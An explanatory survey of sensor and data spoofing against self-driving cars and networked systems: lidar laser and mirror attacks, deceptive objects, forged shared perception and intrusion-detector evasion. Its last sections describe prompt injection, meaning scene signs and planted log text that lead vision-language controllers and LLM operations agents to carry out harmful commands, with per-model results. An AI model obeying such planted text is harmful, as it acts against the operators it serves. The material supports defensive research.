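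Aldeen and colleagues built a detector for false GNSS positions that uses a vision-language model. The model receives up to twelve pictures from the last four seconds and a sentence that gives the changes in speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn, and it classifies the manoeuvre as straight, stopped, left or right. Separate rule-based software derives the manoeuvre from GNSS. It recognises a turn when the position passes from one mapped road to another, and movement when successive positions imply more than 2 metres a second. For a turn, the system raises an alarm if fewer than four of the last eight pictures give the same direction as GNSS.

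The team trained two such models on drives in Tokyo and tested them on its own drive in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The models recognised the manoeuvre in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 23 to 32 per cent without this training. When given only the sensor readings and no pictures, they were 82 to 86 per cent accurate.

For the attacks, the team altered the GNSS coordinates of the recorded drive in software and moved the false routes onto real roads.

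| False GNSS data | Examples | Caught by LLaVA-Next-Video | Caught by NVILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in the wrong direction | 10 turns | 10 | 10 |
| Movement while the car stands still | 20 clips | 20 | 20 |
| Standstill while the car moves | 60 clips | 56 | 53 |

Some of the errors in the last row were harmless. The models classified a few straight clips as turns, but still recognised that the car was moving. If those clips count as caught, the scores rise to 57 and 55 out of 60, and the miss rates fall to 5 and 8 per cent.

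A perfect score on ten turns is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the turns were independent, a detector that misses a quarter of all wrong turns would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen. A detector that misses about 14 per cent of clips with false movement would catch all 20 about as often. The clips are probably less informative than that, because the team cut them from continuous recordings with overlapping windows.

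The study also gives no false alarm rate on genuine GNSS data, which a car maker would need before anything else. The first model recognised only 83 per cent of the straight clips in the manoeuvre test. The system raises an alarm only after several matching results, which should remove many such errors, but how many remain is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the language model adds. A few lines of ordinary code could detect when GNSS shows a car moving while its wheels stand still, or turning left while its gyroscope measures a right turn. The system already compares GNSS speed with wheel speed first and calls the model only to confirm a lasting difference, but Aldeen and colleagues do not test such a rule on its own. The model needs about half a second per call and 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics processor. Skipping the model while speed and rate of turn are steady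 removed 86 per cent of the calls.

This check would probably miss FusionRipper, and Aldeen and colleagues place slow drift outside its scope. If false GNSS positions shift a car sideways by 0.9 metres, the coordinates, camera and gyroscope all still indicate that it is going straight. Aldeen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system would withstand a simultaneous attack on GNSS and the camera. They base this on other researchers' work on vision-language models and did not alter the camera images in any of their own tests.

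To detect sideways drift, both Shen's and Aldeen's teams suggest camera-based lane detection, which measures the car's position within its lane, the quantity that FusionRipper changes. Many ordinary cars already had lane detection in 2020, but Apollo then used it only to calibrate cameras and Autoware did not use it at all. Lane detection has to allow for intended lane changes and worn or missing markings, and attackers can cause it to fail by placing objects on the road. Even if a car detected every attack, it would still lack a reliable position. Shen and colleagues point out that it might then stop in the middle of a highway lane because it can no longer locate the shoulder.

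## False signals and deceptive objects at the sensor

Lidar and cameras are the usual checks on a false GNSS position, but an attacker can deceive them too, without tampering with the vehicle's network or clocks. The roadside lasers and light-absorbing cloth that disturbed map-matching worked this way. Similar methods can hide a pedestrian or make the vehicle detect a car that isn't there.

Suppose a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The cause may be a false signal, such as laser light that someone fired into the lidar, which kept the pedestrian's points from reaching the software. It may be a deceptive object, such as a large box the pedestrian was carrying. In that case every lidar point was correct, but the detection network did not recognise the combined shape as a person. Or the car may have misread a genuine measurement, for example if its camera recorded a roadside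 placard with the words "drive on" and a controller built on a language model treated them as an instruction.

Each cause of false lidar points needs its own defence. A lidar that recognises its own pulses can reject an attacker's laser, but not reflections from a physical object placed to deceive it. It is often impossible to identify the cause from the data. According to *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022), a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in the right place can all produce the same false points.

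### How laser light adds and removes points

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds means a surface 15 metres away. The receiver accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is listening. To add a point at 15 metres, an attacker's pulse has to arrive 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires in that direction. Many such pulses, each timed for a different direction, can form the outline of a car. This works only if the attacker can predict when the lidar will fire and where it will be pointing. Older lidars repeat a fixed pattern, which makes that possible.

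Newer lidars randomly vary when they fire. If the lidar fires a time δ later than the attacker expects, the false echo seems to return δ sooner, and the false point moves closer by c·δ/2. With random shifts spread over 200 nanoseconds, false points meant to form a flat surface scatter over 30 metres.

Removing points takes much less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses stronger than the real echoes, so the lidar records a false distance instead of the true one. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, with no structure left that software could use to rebuild the scene. Its method therefore uses the full waveform of the returning light, before the lidar reduces it to points.

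Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced it so that neighbouring lidars would not disturb one another, and they don't publish the details, but the fingerprint is probably the gap between two successive pulses. The receiver then ignores echoes with a different gap. A fast, regular train of false pulses can still match the gap by accident. If the false pulses are a time p apart and the receiver tolerates an error of w in either direction, the chance of a match is about

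2w / p

as long as this is below 1. Halving the spacing therefore doubles the chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but every extra pulse adds laser power, which eye safety limits.

### From the laboratory to 60 kilometres an hour

The first lidar spoofing experiments date from 2015. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes how attackers first recorded and relayed a lidar's own signals, then in 2017 injected counterfeit signals into a stand-alone Velodyne VLP-16. The 2017 team also proposed random pulse directions and waveforms as defences. In 2019 another team found that a learned detector made spoofing harder, because false points were not automatically detected as an obstacle. After optimising the points for the detector, the team claimed a success rate of 75 per cent. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that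 this attack placed a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of Baidu's Apollo system.

The number of false points that attackers can inject into lidar data has grown quickly. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported at most 200 stable points, and by 2023 a laser attack called PLA-LiDAR had reached 4,200. But *Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) pointed out that much of the evidence came from one lidar model, the VLP-16.

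In 2024 Sato and co-authors tested newer lidars. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that random timing and fingerprinting hindered attacks that inject a chosen pattern of points. Random timing made phantom objects much harder to produce, but it did not protect real objects from disappearing. A high-frequency removal attack by Sato's team needed no synchronisation and hid five saloon cars, though it had little effect on lidars with fingerprinting.

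All of these tests took place at short range, with the target stationary or moving at no more than about 5 kilometres an hour. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside system that tracks an approaching lidar from 110 metres away. It also describes a version of the removal attack that counters fingerprinting by concentrating the pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the target area. On three commercial lidars, this attack removed more than 96 per cent of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

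Against a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour, the older removal attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The adapted attack succeeded every time down to 40 metres. If it failed at closer range, the car would have about 1.2 seconds, the time it takes to travel 20 metres, to react before it had to brake at full force. The team also injected more than 1,000 false points at 60 kilometres an hour, but that attack works only on older lidars with predictable timing.

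The tests at 60 kilometres an hour measured what the lidar and the detector missed. In a separate test of the effect on driving, a vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect a mock car and hit it. Sato and colleagues report that they ran this test at 5 kilometres an hour, at night, on a private road. Together, these results make a high-speed collision plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

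*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip designed to resist attackers who know how the defence works but cannot predict the random parameters of each shot. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes a different attack, in which radio waves cause electromagnetic interference in a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam steering. These attacks corrupt data at the sensor, so everything downstream works with false data.

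### How nine detectors respond

Attack studies mostly tested their false points on early detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) measured how nine more recent detectors respond. It imitated both kinds of lidar attack by altering recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset in software, without using a laser.

To add a false vehicle, the program copied the points of a real recorded vehicle into another scene, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. It deleted false points that lay behind real surfaces, and nearly all real points that the false vehicle would have hidden. The false vehicle had between 100 and 1,000 points, and either stood still on the road or kept a constant distance from the car. To hide a real vehicle, the program deleted points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around it, using the removal rates Sato and colleagues had measured. Each attack lasted 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds.

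An injection counted as successful if the detector drew a box whose intersection-over-union with the phantom was at least 0.7. A removal counted as successful if no box overlapped the real vehicle by that much. The table gives success rates for a stationary phantom with 500 to 1,000 points and for two widths of removal.

| Detector | Lidar frames used | mAP without attack | Phantom accepted | Vehicle hidden, all points removed (20°) | Vehicle hidden, 90% of points removed (60°) |
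|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

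When the attack removes every point, a detector that uses only the current scan has nothing to detect, so the near-total failure in that column is due to the sensor. The last column is more informative about the learned models, because a tenth of the points remain and some detectors use them better than others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data resist removal better but accept more phantoms. The number of frames a detector uses explains the results in the table at least as well. DSVT scores 74.0 on clean data and accepts 37 per cent of phantoms, while the four-frame CenterPoint scores only 69.1 but accepts 45 per cent. When CenterPoint uses four frames instead of one, the share of phantoms accepted rises from 32 to 45 per cent and the share of vehicles hidden falls from 77 to 59 per cent. Nine detectors, some closely related, are too few to separate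 the two explanations.

The paper's explanation is a common training technique in which engineers copy the points of vehicles from one scene and paste them into others to give a detector more examples. Some end up in places where a real lidar could not have recorded them. An injection attack does almost the same thing, so the detector may learn to accept pasted vehicles. The evidence for this is indirect. When the team gave PHiM a memory of where surfaces should be, it missed slightly fewer hidden vehicles but accepted about two percentage points more phantoms on average. Training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would be a better test.

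These phantoms barely change ordinary accuracy scores. MSF-8f accepted more than half of them in the hardest setting, yet its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false vehicle among all the real ones has little effect on the score. Raising the confidence threshold would remove only some of the phantoms, since in most settings at least a fifth of those accepted had a confidence above 0.7.

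The overlap threshold also probably makes the injection figures understate the danger and the removal figures overstate it. As in the tests with late lidar scans, a slightly misplaced box doesn't count as a detection, even if it would make the car brake.

### Real objects that detectors miss

The lidar still works correctly when it scans a deceptive object. In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for combinations of everyday objects that hide the person carrying them from a lidar detector. A generative model produced three-dimensional figures from short descriptions, such as a person holding an umbrella over their head, and an optimiser varied the description to lower the detector's confidence. For the outdoor tests, the team restricted the search to 13 real objects that a volunteer could carry.

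At a test field, a volunteer carrying such objects walked towards a parked car with a 128-beam lidar. Six detection networks missed the volunteer in 81.6 to 90.6 per cent of cases, and in 72.0 to 83.2 per cent when the volunteer crossed sideways. The results do not include a miss rate for the same person with empty hands, but in simulation the networks missed 4 to 24 per cent of pedestrians who carried nothing.

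Most of the effect seems to come from carrying something bulky rather than from clever design. In the team's comparison of search methods, objects based on randomly chosen descriptions hid the person 71 per cent of the time on average, against 87.7 per cent for optimised ones. Detectors with this weakness would also miss people carrying bulky things for ordinary reasons, such as moving house. The failure is in the learned model, because the lidar still records points from the person and the load. A car using a rule-based obstacle map that marks any solid cluster above the road as occupied would probably still stop.

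Detectors also rely heavily on a few parts of an object. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, calculated which parts of a car's outline contribute most to detection and found that most lie along the edges and corners. They then digitally removed or shifted lidar points in KITTI and nuScenes recordings. When they targeted the most important directions from the sensor first, recall fell by over 15 percentage points more than in an attack that ignored importance, and they altered 25 to 50 per cent fewer directions.

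### Mirrors

A mirror is harder to classify because it emits nothing and only reflects the lidar's own laser light, yet the resulting points can be badly wrong. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away, continues to a wall 4 metres from the mirror and returns by the same route, it travels 18 metres, so the lidar reports a surface at 9 metres. The software places that point in the direction the pulse was sent, 4 metres behind the mirror, where there may be only empty road. If the mirror sends the pulse towards the sky or the ground, the lidar fails to detect the object behind the mirror.

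Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. For removal, they placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone, 4 metres from a stationary car. The cone vanished from the lidar data at all four mirror angles, and Autoware marked its position as free space. The lidar did not detect the mirror either. A sheet of cardboard would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the cardboard.

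To create a false object, the team mounted mirror tiles at a corner and drove towards them at 8 kilometres an hour. With two tiles, Autoware's detector, CenterPoint, reported an unknown object. With four it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six a car with 74 per cent. When Autoware drove the vehicle, also at 8 kilometres an hour, it stopped for the false object. The angle of the tiles determined whether it stopped before the turn, partway through it or abruptly near the end.

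The team then used its measurements to imitate the phantom in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car braked from 25 kilometres an hour to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hit it. The same happened with all three mirror arrangements in the published comparison, including one that produced only about 25 false points. The collisions happened partly because the simple program driving the following car reacted too late. A real vehicle also stopped for the phantom, but the collisions occurred only in simulation.

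In these experiments the lidar measured the travel time correctly. The first error came in the rule-based step that converts time to position, which assumes that the light travelled straight out and back. CenterPoint then found a car-like shape in the false points, much as it would have in real ones. The measurement in a mirror attack is therefore best understood as genuine but misinterpreted, even though someone placed the mirror to deceive the system. Pulse fingerprinting can't help, because every echo has the right fingerprint.

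A thermal camera exposed both tricks. The mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt, and the spot where the lidar falsely detected a car was as warm as the ground around it. Yahia and colleagues show this in example images but give no detection rates. A missing heat signature is also weak evidence that a space is empty, because a concrete block or a car parked overnight may be about as warm as the road. The researchers also suggest training a network to recognise mirror-like reflections by their strength and pulse shape, but have not built one.

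### Cameras, radar, microphones and motion sensors

Attacks on cameras mostly target the software that processes the picture, such as object or face recognition, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*. A false traffic sign is the standard example. According to a daily.dev summary, researchers at the same 2025 conference as Sato and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition and found that some worked every time on one system but did not carry over to others. An important reason was that these systems remember where they have seen a sign. This rule-based memory can correct or prolong an error made by the learned recogniser. To hide a sign, an attack has to work from the moment the sign comes into view, because the system needs only one correct reading to remember it. The system can also remember a false sign after misreading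 it once.

Radar, microphones and motion sensors are vulnerable to false signals in much the same way as lidar. A car radar emits radio waves and calculates distance and speed from their echoes, so a transmitter on the same frequencies can drown out or imitate the echoes. In 2016 Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the obstacle in front of it disappeared from the car's display.

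A microphone can respond to light as well as sound. In *Light Commands*, published in 2020, Sugawara and colleagues aimed lasers at the microphones of voice assistants and varied the brightness to match recorded speech. The devices carried out the silent commands, in one case from 110 metres away. The speech recogniser worked correctly, because the microphone had given it a clear recording of a voice.

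Sound can also disturb the tiny vibrating or spring-mounted parts of accelerometers and gyroscopes. A tone can make an accelerometer's output oscillate as A·sin(2πft + φ). If the device takes F readings a second and f is an exact multiple of F, every reading falls at the same point of the wave and equals A·sin φ. The software then receives what looks like a steady acceleration while the device is at rest. In *WALNUT*, a 2017 laboratory study, Trippel and colleagues used sound to bias the output of three quarters of the 20 accelerometer models they tested. The fault lies in the sensor's mechanics and electronics, so a Kalman filter and a neural network would receive the same false motion.

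### When a second sensor helps

A second type of sensor exposes a deception only if the attack doesn't affect that sensor and the software acts on the difference between the two sensors' readings. Inertial sensors can do this for lidar positioning. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) strengthened their earlier laser attack so that it also works in cities and indoors. They then compared the movement calculated from lidar scans with the movement from inertial sensors. The comparison accurately detected the spoofing and reduced the resulting position error.

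Simply adding a camera has helped object detection less. LoGoNet, the detector in ATLAS that combines lidar and camera, received unaltered images throughout. It still accepted 37 per cent of the phantoms in the hardest setting, a higher share than three of the four single-frame detectors without a camera, and it missed every vehicle that had no lidar points left. One network can't represent all lidar-camera detectors, but this result shows that adding genuine images does not automatically correct errors caused by false lidar data.

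Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, report a similar failure on a real vehicle that combined lidar with cameras. Malicious software they had planted inside the lidar deleted an obstacle from its output. The vehicle drove into the obstacle even though its cameras were working normally.

The choice of rule matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose a lidar misses a real obstacle with probability m₁ and a camera with probability m₂, and the two fail independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses it with probability

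m₁·m₂

while a car that waits for both to agree misses it with probability

m₁ + m₂ − m₁·m₂

If an attacker blinds the lidar, m₁ becomes 1, so the first car depends on its camera and the second never brakes. A phantom object in one sensor, however, is enough to stop the first car but not the second. No fixed rule of this kind protects against both attacks.

Yahia and colleagues propose raising an alarm whenever lidar and camera disagree, but they have not built this check. They explain that it would be difficult because at night a camera often misses real obstacles that the lidar detects, so the two often disagree even without an attacker.

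In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues showed that one object can also deceive both a camera and a lidar. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its lidar points, so they altered the surface of objects such as traffic cones until the detectors for both sensors missed them. They 3D-printed the altered objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidars, but tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where Apollo hit the object. A consistency check between the two detectors would not have caught the attack, because neither detected the object.

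### Text that a controller obeys

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use vision-language models to interpret a scene and choose an action. These models can read text in the scene, but they don't reliably distinguish it from their operator's instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues placed signs with short written commands in the scene and used a second model to search for effective wording. The attack worked on systems for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a small real robotic vehicle. Only the vehicle test was physical, and it provides little evidence of how a full-sized car would respond in traffic.

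The camera records such a sign accurately, and the model usually has to read the words correctly for the attack to work. The error occurs when the model then treats those words as instructions. Adding cameras or authenticating the image would not prevent this, because the sign is really there and the image of it is genuine. A conventional sign recogniser doesn't have this particular weakness, because it can only choose from a fixed list of traffic signs and cannot follow written instructions.

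## Forged, altered and missing network data

Many systems act on measurements they receive from other machines over a network. A car may brake for an obstacle that only another car's lidar has detected, and a program that runs a data centre may change a setting because of a line in a server's log. The receiver cannot repeat the measurement, so it has to assess whether the message is reliable.

### One message, four faults

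Suppose car A sends car B a radio message saying that, at 12:00:00, it detected a stationary vehicle blocking B's lane 40 metres ahead of B. A's computer adds a digital signature, a number it calculates from the whole message and a secret key. B checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone without the secret key wrote the message or changed even one digit of it.

| Fault | What happens to A's warning | Signature check |
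|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | someone without A's key sends it in A's name, or alters it on the way | fails |
| False content from a genuine sender | an attacker who controls A's computer invents the obstacle, and A signs the message as usual | passes |
| Late data | the message reaches B two seconds after the measurement | passes |
| Lost data | a jammer drowns the message | nothing to check |

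Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that security standards for vehicle radio don't prevent false content, because an attacker who controls a participating car can change the data before the software puts it in a protected message.

B can detect a late message by comparing the signed time with its own clock, but only if its clock and the sender's are both right. If spoofed GNSS signals have set B's clock two seconds slow, the old warning looks fresh. If they have set it two seconds fast, B may discard every fresh message as stale.

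When a message from A is lost, B may not be able to tell whether a warning was jammed or the road is clear. If A transmits ten times a second, even when it has nothing to report, B can detect a gap within a few tenths of a second. But B still can't determine what the missing messages contained.

### False data from a participant in shared perception

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles pool their sensor data by radio so each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw lidar points, boxes around detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes partway through detection. Most research uses feature maps because they need less bandwidth than points and keep more detail than boxes.

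Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls one participating vehicle and has a copy of the detection network. The attacker tries either to add a nonexistent vehicle to the victim's results or to remove a real one. To add a vehicle to shared lidar points, the attacker's program calculates where the attacking vehicle's laser beams would have hit the invented vehicle and moves the points there.

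Removing an object is harder because vehicles the attacker does not control still send points from it. When the attacker replaced its own points with bare ground, the object disappeared in only 5 per cent of cases. The full attack adds points that form a surface the detector does not recognise as a vehicle. For feature maps, the program alters the numbers directly. It prepares each attack from the previous lidar scan, about 100 milliseconds earlier, so that the false data arrive on time.

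The team ran 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five vehicles sharing data. The table gives the success rates.

| What the vehicles share | False vehicle added | Real vehicle removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Attempts to remove an object almost never worked when vehicles shared finished detection boxes, because one honest vehicle's report was enough to keep the object in the results. The same rule lets a single false report add a vehicle. The success rates for adding vehicles are somewhat inflated, since any overlap between the detected box and the intended location counted as a success.

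The team also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and applied the attacks to the recordings. In one replay, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for a fake vehicle that seemed to be crossing its path. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision.

### Checking what the vehicles claim

The same paper proposes a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle uses rule-based geometry to divide the road into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends this map to the others. CAD raises an alarm if the shared perception places an object on ground that an honest vehicle has found free, or leaves out an object on occupied ground. CAD fails if no honest vehicle can see the affected area.

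CAD caught 81 to 84 per cent of attacks, depending on the type, but the paper's abstract gives 91.5 per cent. The higher figure probably excludes attacks that failed anyway. If every attack CAD detected was a successful one, it caught 91.6 per cent of the successful attacks on lidar points and feature maps.

Late data affected the defence, CAD, more than the attacks. When each lidar scan had a 50 per cent chance of being delayed by 100 milliseconds, the attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the honest vehicles' maps no longer matched one another. With the false alarm rate held below 5 per cent, CAD caught only 35 per cent of the objects the attacker had added and 15 per cent of those it had removed. These shares rose to 60 and 40 per cent when CAD first moved each object forward according to its measured speed. Losing a tenth of all messages lowered the attacks' success rates by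 10 to 20 per cent, partly because some of the attacker's own messages were lost.

CAD also ignores small disagreements, because even unaltered maps never match perfectly. It raises an alarm only when the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. If an attacker shifts the box around a real 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways, the false box covers only 2 square metres of new ground, too little to trigger an alarm.

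*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack called PosePert, which shifts the apparent positions of objects. The attacker alters shared feature maps so that a car in the next lane seems to move slightly towards the victim in each of three frames. The victim's tracking software follows the false positions, and its prediction software then predicts that the car will change lanes. The same method can make an obstacle seem to be outside the victim's lane.

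In simulated recordings, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 19 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the detection network and on what the attacker knew about the prediction software. In recordings from real vehicles, this happened in 7 to 11 per cent of cases. The cars in the real recordings started further apart, which may explain part of the difference.

The team then ran the attack in a driving simulator where the victim car reacted to what it perceived. The car braked without cause in 9 of 12 drives, losing an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour. It braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 drives towards a partly blocked lane. The samples are small, but they show that half-metre errors can change how a car drives.

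CAD detected only 5 to 13 per cent of these attacks. Two methods that look for unusual feature maps detected 4 to 9 per cent, at a threshold that also flags 5 per cent of cases without an attack, so they did little better than chance. The attack changes at most a few hundred of about 140,000 locations on the map, which makes the change hard to detect among the unaltered locations.

PoseGuard, the paper's own defence, compares only the part of the map around objects that could affect the victim's driving. At the same false alarm rate, it detected 58 to 84 per cent of attacks on the simulated recordings and about half on the real ones. However, it depends on the attacker amplifying the false features to outweigh those from honest vehicles. Without this amplification, the attack succeeded less often but still moved the box as intended 42 to 68 per cent of the time in single-frame tests, and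 PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 per cent of attempts.

### Intrusion detection and working packets

Network operators also use learned systems to recognise attacks in ordinary computer traffic. Conventional intrusion detectors such as Snort and Suricata compare the content of data packets with a list of written patterns of known attacks, called signatures (unrelated to cryptographic signatures). *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes these detectors as precise on known attacks but unable to detect new ones or anything in encrypted content.

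Most learned detectors instead use statistics about a flow, which is all the packets of one connection. A program calculates 80 or more numbers for each flow, such as packet lengths and the gaps between packets. A classifier, often a large set of decision trees, then labels the flow as normal or malicious. These detectors do well on standard benchmarks, but they need the complete flow, so they can't stop an attack at its first packet. The paper proposes a rival to both approaches, so it may overemphasize their weaknesses.

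Many studies attack such a classifier in feature space, meaning they change its input numbers directly. This can produce combinations that no real traffic could have. Suppose a malicious flow has 10 packets totaling 6,000 bytes, an average of 600 bytes per packet. A feature-space attack may get the classifier to accept the flow by changing only the average, to 300. But the average is the total divided by the number of packets, so it cannot change in real traffic unless at least one of those numbers also changes.

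A real attacker has to send packets that still do their job. If the attacker lowers the average by adding harmless packets of 60 bytes, the number n needed follows from

(6,000 + 60n) / (10 + n) = 300

which gives n = 12.5, so the attacker needs 13 extra packets. The flow now has 23 packets and 6,780 bytes, and probably lasts longer. Each of these changes alters other statistics, and the classifier may find the new combination more suspicious than the original. The extra packets must also not disturb the connection.

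In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2021), Han, Wang and colleagues changed the timing of real malicious traffic and inserted extra packets while preserving its function. Some of the altered traffic still evaded machine-learning detectors, so the need to preserve function makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

Changing the timing of traffic would do little against a signature rule, because the malicious content would still match the pattern. To evade the rule, the attacker would have to rewrite or encrypt that content, which might not affect a detector that uses only packet sizes and timing. Running both would force the attacker to evade two different kinds of detection at once. Attackers may not need access to the detector they want to evade, since an adversarial input made for one model often works on another.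 *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) deals with this transfer between learned intrusion detectors.

### Planted text in logs

Language models bring a different risk to network operations because they can treat a measurement or log entry as advice. Companies have begun to use them as agents that investigate faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. The agents work from telemetry, which includes the system's logs, performance figures and request records.

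Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) that an outsider can put text into these records without breaking into anything. Servers usually log failed requests along with part of what the user sent. An attacker can send faulty requests that contain a plausible but false explanation of the failure and a harmful remedy, such as reverting to an old software version with a known security hole. The resulting burst of errors also triggers the alert that starts the agent's investigation. A signature on the log would still be valid, because the server itself wrote the entry.

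Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three sample applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They combined two agent designs, two language models and three harmful remedies, and ran each combination five times on each application, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed or applied the attacker's remedy. The researchers used a separate language model to judge success, and found no errors in its verdicts on the 20 runs they checked by hand.

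The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials overall, 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since replaced both with much stronger models. The success rate was lowest for the hotel service, where the attacker's text could appear only in recorded web addresses, which distort spaces and punctuation.

Ordinary prompt injection, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, never worked in a comparison on the social network, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of those runs. The false diagnosis worked better because it seemed to help with the agent's task. Two commercial or openly available prompt-injection filters, from Microsoft and Meta, missed all of these texts, and a third filter, from academic research, caught 15 per cent.

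In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) studied the same question in eight models from seven companies. Shah gave each model 42 log entries and similar records, five times each. Of these records, 32 contained planted commands and 10 were harmless. The models could issue commands, but the test software intercepted them all. The table shows how often each model issued the planted command word for word, and how often it issued any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous.

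| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
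| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The column for harmless logs shows how often each model issued dangerous commands without planted text. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about as often as it did with planted text, so its 15.6 per cent rate of dangerous commands is not evidence of manipulation, but its 8.8 per cent rate of planted commands is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but the planted text did affect it, since it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs. It also recognised the attack in 72 per cent of trials, so recognising an attack did not always prevent a harmful action.

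Commercial filters also missed nearly all of the 32 planted texts. Microsoft's found one and Google's found none, although both recognised the same texts without the log formatting around them. A single author wrote all the log entries by hand and identified dangerous commands by simple text patterns, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between models.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on security logs, asking it to classify attacks, recommend a response or write a summary. A classification counted as manipulated if the model labelled an attack harmless, and a recommendation if it advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction or judged the activity harmless when the log contradicted this. Summaries could fail in more ways, so the manipulation rates for the three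 tasks are not directly comparable.

A conventional script can't be persuaded this way. If its only rule is to restart a server after 100 errors in a minute, an attacker can cause a needless restart by sending 100 faulty requests. The wording of those requests has no effect, so the attacker can't make the script install anything.

### Filtering what users wrote

AIOpsShield, a filter proposed by Pasquini and colleagues, gives language-model agents some protection by removing telemetry text that outsiders could have written. Before deploying the agent, the operator sends the system many faulty requests containing a unique marker word. An attacker could also place text wherever the marker appears in the telemetry. For each log entry containing the marker, a language model then writes a template that separates the user's text from the rest.

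During operation, ordinary software uses the templates to replace the user's text with a label such as "User#12" before the agent receives the entry. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. The filter needed 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the team repeated its attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded.

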